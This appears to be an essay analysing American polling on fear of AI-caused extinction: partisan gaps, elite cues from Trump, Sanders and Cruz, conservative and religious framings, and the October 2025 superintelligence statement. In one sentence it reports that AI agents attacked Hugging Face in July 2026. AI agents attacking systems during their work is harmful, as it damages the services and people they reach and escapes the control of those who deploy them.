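Pew asks people to weigh their concern about AI "in daily life" against their excitement. A man who loves the chatbot that helps him run his business but fears that a later system could kill everyone might tell Pew that he is equally concerned and excited. That answer would leave him out of Pew's headline figure, though he would count towards YouGov's. Someone who is merely tired of AI-written essays would count towards Pew's figure only.

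Pew's figure can also change without any change in people's fears, if they become more or less excited. This may be what happened among Republicans, whose general concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025 while conservatives' worry about extinction ended up where it had started. In a 2026 Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the two parties viewed AI companies similarly in 2024, and it connects the later split with a new administration that promotes AI and has removed earlier federal oversight.

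The size of a party gap also depends on whether pollsters count everyone who sees some risk or only those who see serious risk. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) call AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue" because 84.2% of Republicans, 85.2% of Democrats and 86.8% of independents considered it at least somewhat risky for society. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious" in a poll held from 18 to 21 September 2026. Both results can be right, because a measure that counts about 85% of every group can hide large differences in how alarmed the groups are.

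On policy questions, Rethink Priorities found in April 2023 that political identity made no difference to support for a pause in AI research, although Democrats were more supportive of regulation. Tech Brew lists three later sets of surveys, from the University of Maryland, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the AI Policy Institute, that also found broad agreement between the parties.

### How elite cues work

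One common explanation for a party gap is the elite cue, a signal from a party leader or other trusted figure about what to think on an unfamiliar issue. Suppose a voter has never thought about superintelligence. A politician she trusts on taxes and immigration says the danger is invented, and she hears the same claim on the programmes she watches. She can't check it, but she assumes he knows more than she does and wants the same things, so she adopts his view. A supporter of the other party hears the same remark and becomes more worried, because he expects this politician to be wrong. If this happens to enough people, worry about AI becomes a sign of which party someone supports, and new supporters learn their party's view on AI along with its other positions.

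The voter is deferring to a party leader and may be no less reasonable than someone who defers to Geoffrey Hinton, though a party leader's expertise is in politics rather than AI.

Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope tested how strong such signals can be in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019). They used issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. They divided participants at random into three groups. They told one group that Trump supported the liberal position, told another that he supported the conservative one, and did not mention him to the third. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they were told Trump supported. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics moved the most.

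The experiment covered ordinary subjects such as taxes and the minimum wage. People have weaker opinions about superintelligence, so a leader might influence those opinions more. But Barber and Pope mentioned Trump immediately before people answered. People may not hear a leader's remark in the news, or may forget it before a pollster calls.

If party leaders caused the gap between parties in concern about AI extinction, we would expect opinion to change after their statements, not before. We would also expect people who follow politics to change their views first, because others don't hear the statements.

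### Trump's statements and the dates of the polls

On 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. This looks like a clear example of an elite cue, but it came too late to explain YouGov's trend. YouGov had published its figures on liberals and conservatives by the following day, so hardly anyone in that poll could have heard Trump's remark before answering. The party gap in YouGov's question about "a technology" was already more than six months old.

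The poll that found Republicans much less likely to call AI's risks very serious began four days after the remark. It is unclear whether Trump caused the 24-point gap, since there are no earlier party figures for that question and the gap could have been just as large in August.

Even a powerful remark might not show up in an ordinary poll. Suppose 44% of Republicans are worried about extinction from AI, half of all Republicans hear Trump call the risk a hoax, and a fifth of the worried ones who hear him stop worrying. Concern among Republicans would fall by 4.4 points. A poll of 2,000 adults includes roughly 700 Republicans, so the margin of error for a change in their concern between two such polls is about five points.

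Earlier signals from Trump and his administration are a more likely explanation for the rise in concern among liberals. Trump was already dismissing fears about AI and jobs in March 2026, and his administration had favoured the industry since it took office in January 2025. The timing roughly fits, because most of the rise among liberals probably came after he returned to office. At the end of 2024, only 36% of all Americans were concerned about AI ending humanity. Liberals are about a quarter of the population, so if 61% of them had been concerned by then, only about 28% of everyone else could have been. That is unlikely, given that 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023.

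Liberals may have become more afraid of AI because they saw it as the project of a president and companies they distrusted. Anderson and Bishop found that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, but only 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, a third trusted the European Union and 54% trusted the United States. But AI also became much more capable over the same period, and in July 2026 the public learned that AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. These events could have alarmed liberals even if politics had played no part.

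The events should have alarmed conservatives too, but conservatives' concern did not rise. Either the events persuaded only people who already distrusted the industry, or they also worried conservatives but reassurance from Republican leaders offset the effect. Two polls three years apart can't show which explanation is right.

Trump's position has since become harder to follow. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". A loyal Republican could conclude that the risk of extinction is a hoax but that some safety rules are acceptable.

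### Sanders, Cruz and the Democrats

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, which is the clearest sign of concern on the left. Many liberals trust him, so his support could lead people who are vaguely worried about AI to demand a particular law. It may also make a ban less attractive to the many conservatives who regard him as a socialist.

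Other Democrats have asked for less. Two days after Trump's "hoax" remark, Common Dreams quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen as wanting to "pump the brakes" until the country has mandatory safeguards and thorough testing. Liberals were already much more worried than conservatives by then, so he and Sanders may be responding to their voters at least as much as leading them.

Republican senator Ted Cruz has also expressed alarm about advanced AI, which is more surprising because he had opposed AI regulation on the grounds that it would put America behind China. His alarm should persuade Republicans more than Sanders's does, because they can't attribute it to left-wing politics. It also makes the party's position less clear. When leaders of the same party disagree, their followers have no single position to copy and are more likely to rely on what they already think.

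Before these statements, voters had not settled on a party to trust with AI. *Poll* (Smith, 2026) describes an NBC News poll in which 20% of registered voters thought Republicans would handle AI better, 19% thought Democrats would, and 33% chose neither. In the same poll, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, so a politician from either party who took up the issue in March 2026 could have appealed to a worried majority.

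### A warning for national conservatives

People who want to warn conservatives about AI have tried to present the danger in conservative terms. In September 2025, a psychology professor gave a talk called "Artificial Superintelligence would ruin everything" at the National Conservatism conference in Washington. JD Vance had made his name as a speaker at the conference, and about 1,200 people had registered for the 2025 meeting, including Trump administration staff. The professor, himself a conservative, thought that AI safety campaigners mostly leaned left and were neglecting possible allies in the Republican Party, which controlled the presidency and Congress.

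He told the audience his p(doom) was well over 50%. But he had found that many listeners considered extinction too speculative or too distant, so he spent most of the talk on what superintelligence would do to education, work, marriage and religion if humanity survived. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would cross the country's "digital borders", take people's jobs and never assimilate. He said families would depend on government payments funded by AI companies, and young people would prefer artificial partners to spouses. He called superintelligence "a false god" and asked for a worldwide halt to its development.

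Other people who worry about AI disagreed about whether the professor should have put it this way. One critic was happy to see anyone warn conservatives about an AI takeover, but thought it disrespectful and manipulative for the professor to sound as if he shared their fear of atheism and genetic engineering if he didn't. The professor replied that he had been an atheist for decades and was now an agnostic. He said he had no objection to modest genetic selection for health, but strongly opposed replacing humanity with machines.

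This only partly answers the criticism. His fear of human replacement was sincere, and he had a right to explain it to people who would recognise it. But he had also mocked AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" with a god-shaped hole in their souls, and a listener would probably not have guessed that he was not a believer himself.

Another critic challenged the professor's claim that people who know more about AI generally have a higher p(doom), noting that thousands of people with deep knowledge of AI are building it. The professor then narrowed the claim to people who know more about AI risk and AI safety. The evidence for the narrower claim is also weak, because familiarity with AI safety ideas was only loosely linked to concern in Field's survey.

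The professor thought the talk had gone well. He got good questions and an interview with a contributor to *War Room*, the programme of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Nobody surveyed the audience before and after, so we don't know whether the talk changed any minds. His choice of themes got some support the following month from Trippenbach and colleagues' message test, in which messages about jobs and children did much better than messages about extinction. The first critic thought his warning against relying on technology companies to pay everyone's income should work at least as well on the left.

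### Evangelical and Catholic versions

Religious leaders and media have their own reasons to discuss AI risk, and their followers may trust them more than scientists or politicians. People in the Clearer Thinking study who worried about AI were also slightly more spiritual than average.

*The Washington Stand* is a news site run by the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian campaign group. Its article *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) begins with chief executives at a 2023 Yale University summit who thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. The article doesn't explain how this might happen or return to it, and goes on to cover romantic chatbots, children whom chatbots have encouraged to kill themselves, scams, schools and data centres. Robert Maginnis, a fellow at the council, tells the site that women who ask whether society is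 adopting AI too fast are showing prudence, not fear.

This article says that AI threatens families and might also threaten everyone's survival, which fits what conservatives already worry about. In YouGov's survey of early 2026, 75% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats were concerned about technology's effect on moral values, one of the few subjects on which Republicans were more worried. But evangelical coverage of AI doesn't simply repeat the Republican position. The article also quotes a long passage about the carbon emissions and water use of data centres, while only 39% of Republicans worried about technology's effect on the environment, compared with 75% of Democrats.

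The Vatican mentions extinction more directly, but in connection with war. *Antiqua et Nova*, its long note on AI published in January 2025, starts from human dignity and discusses work, education, health care and relationships. Its passage on autonomous weapons describes some AI researchers' concern that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or even of humanity, and asks people to take this danger seriously. This concern is closer to the fear of misuse than to the argument that a misaligned AI would escape control. The note also warns against treating AI as a substitute for God. The speaker at the National Conservatism conference made the same religious objection, but combined it with an attack on liberals.

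Within days of his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". A pope can reach Catholics in both American parties and in countries where Trump and Sanders have little influence. But a Catholic could accept everything Leo said in that address and still think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction. Pollsters would need to ask churchgoers specifically about extinction to find out whether statements like these affect belief in it.

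### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be built safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as they had signed the extinction statement of 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also signed the 2023 statement, but they did not sign this one.

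The other signatories were a deliberately unusual mix, including Bannon; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; Susan Rice, who had advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden; Prince Harry and his wife Meghan; and Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. People as different as Beck and Rice could sign without sharing the same fear because the statement proposed one policy and gave many reasons for it. Its short preamble mentioned the loss of work, freedom, dignity and control, as well as risks to national security and possible extinction.

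A mixed list like this works against the usual effect of elite cues. Conservatives who suspect that the danger is a left-wing invention and liberals who suspect a right-wing panic can each see a name from their own side, Bannon's or Rice's. Opponents also have a harder time dismissing all the signatories with the same insult.

The statement probably had little effect on the general public. Most voters don't read lists of signatories, and many who heard about this one would have heard about only one or two celebrities who signed it. Bannon also isn't a party leader whose word could easily outweigh the president's. Conservatives were no more worried about extinction eleven months after the statement than they had been in 2023, although we can't know how worried they would have been without it.

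### Reaching one side without losing the other

Campaigners have good reason to approach conservatives because fewer than half of conservatives say they are concerned about AI ending humanity. A law also needs support from both parties to survive a change of government. Warnings about families or national borders may reach people who would ignore a computer scientist's warning about misaligned goals.

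A speaker who wins over one side by attacking the other risks alienating the other. The organisers of the conference posted the professor's speech on YouTube and the technology site The Verge reported on it, so liberals could hear him describe AI developers as people like themselves and AI safety as a conservative cause. Sanders runs the same risk with conservatives whenever he presents a ban as part of a fight against billionaires.

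So far, concern has risen even as the party gap has grown. With liberals and conservatives weighted equally, 43.5% were concerned in 2023 and 52.5% in September 2026. Even with more people concerned, a law might be harder to pass, because a Republican senator can more easily ignore an issue that mostly troubles liberals. Partisan division can also spread to views of the scientists, as it already has among Americans on climate change.

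I think the safest approach is for conservatives to warn conservatives and liberals to warn liberals, with both asking for the same policy and neither blaming the other side for the danger. Famous people attempted this in the October statement. Researchers could test the approach by describing the same ban on superintelligence to several thousand Americans and telling them, at random, that Sanders supports it, that Bannon does, that both do, or nothing about who supports it. If naming both men wins over more Republicans than naming Sanders alone, without losing the Democrats he brings, a mixed coalition is worth assembling.
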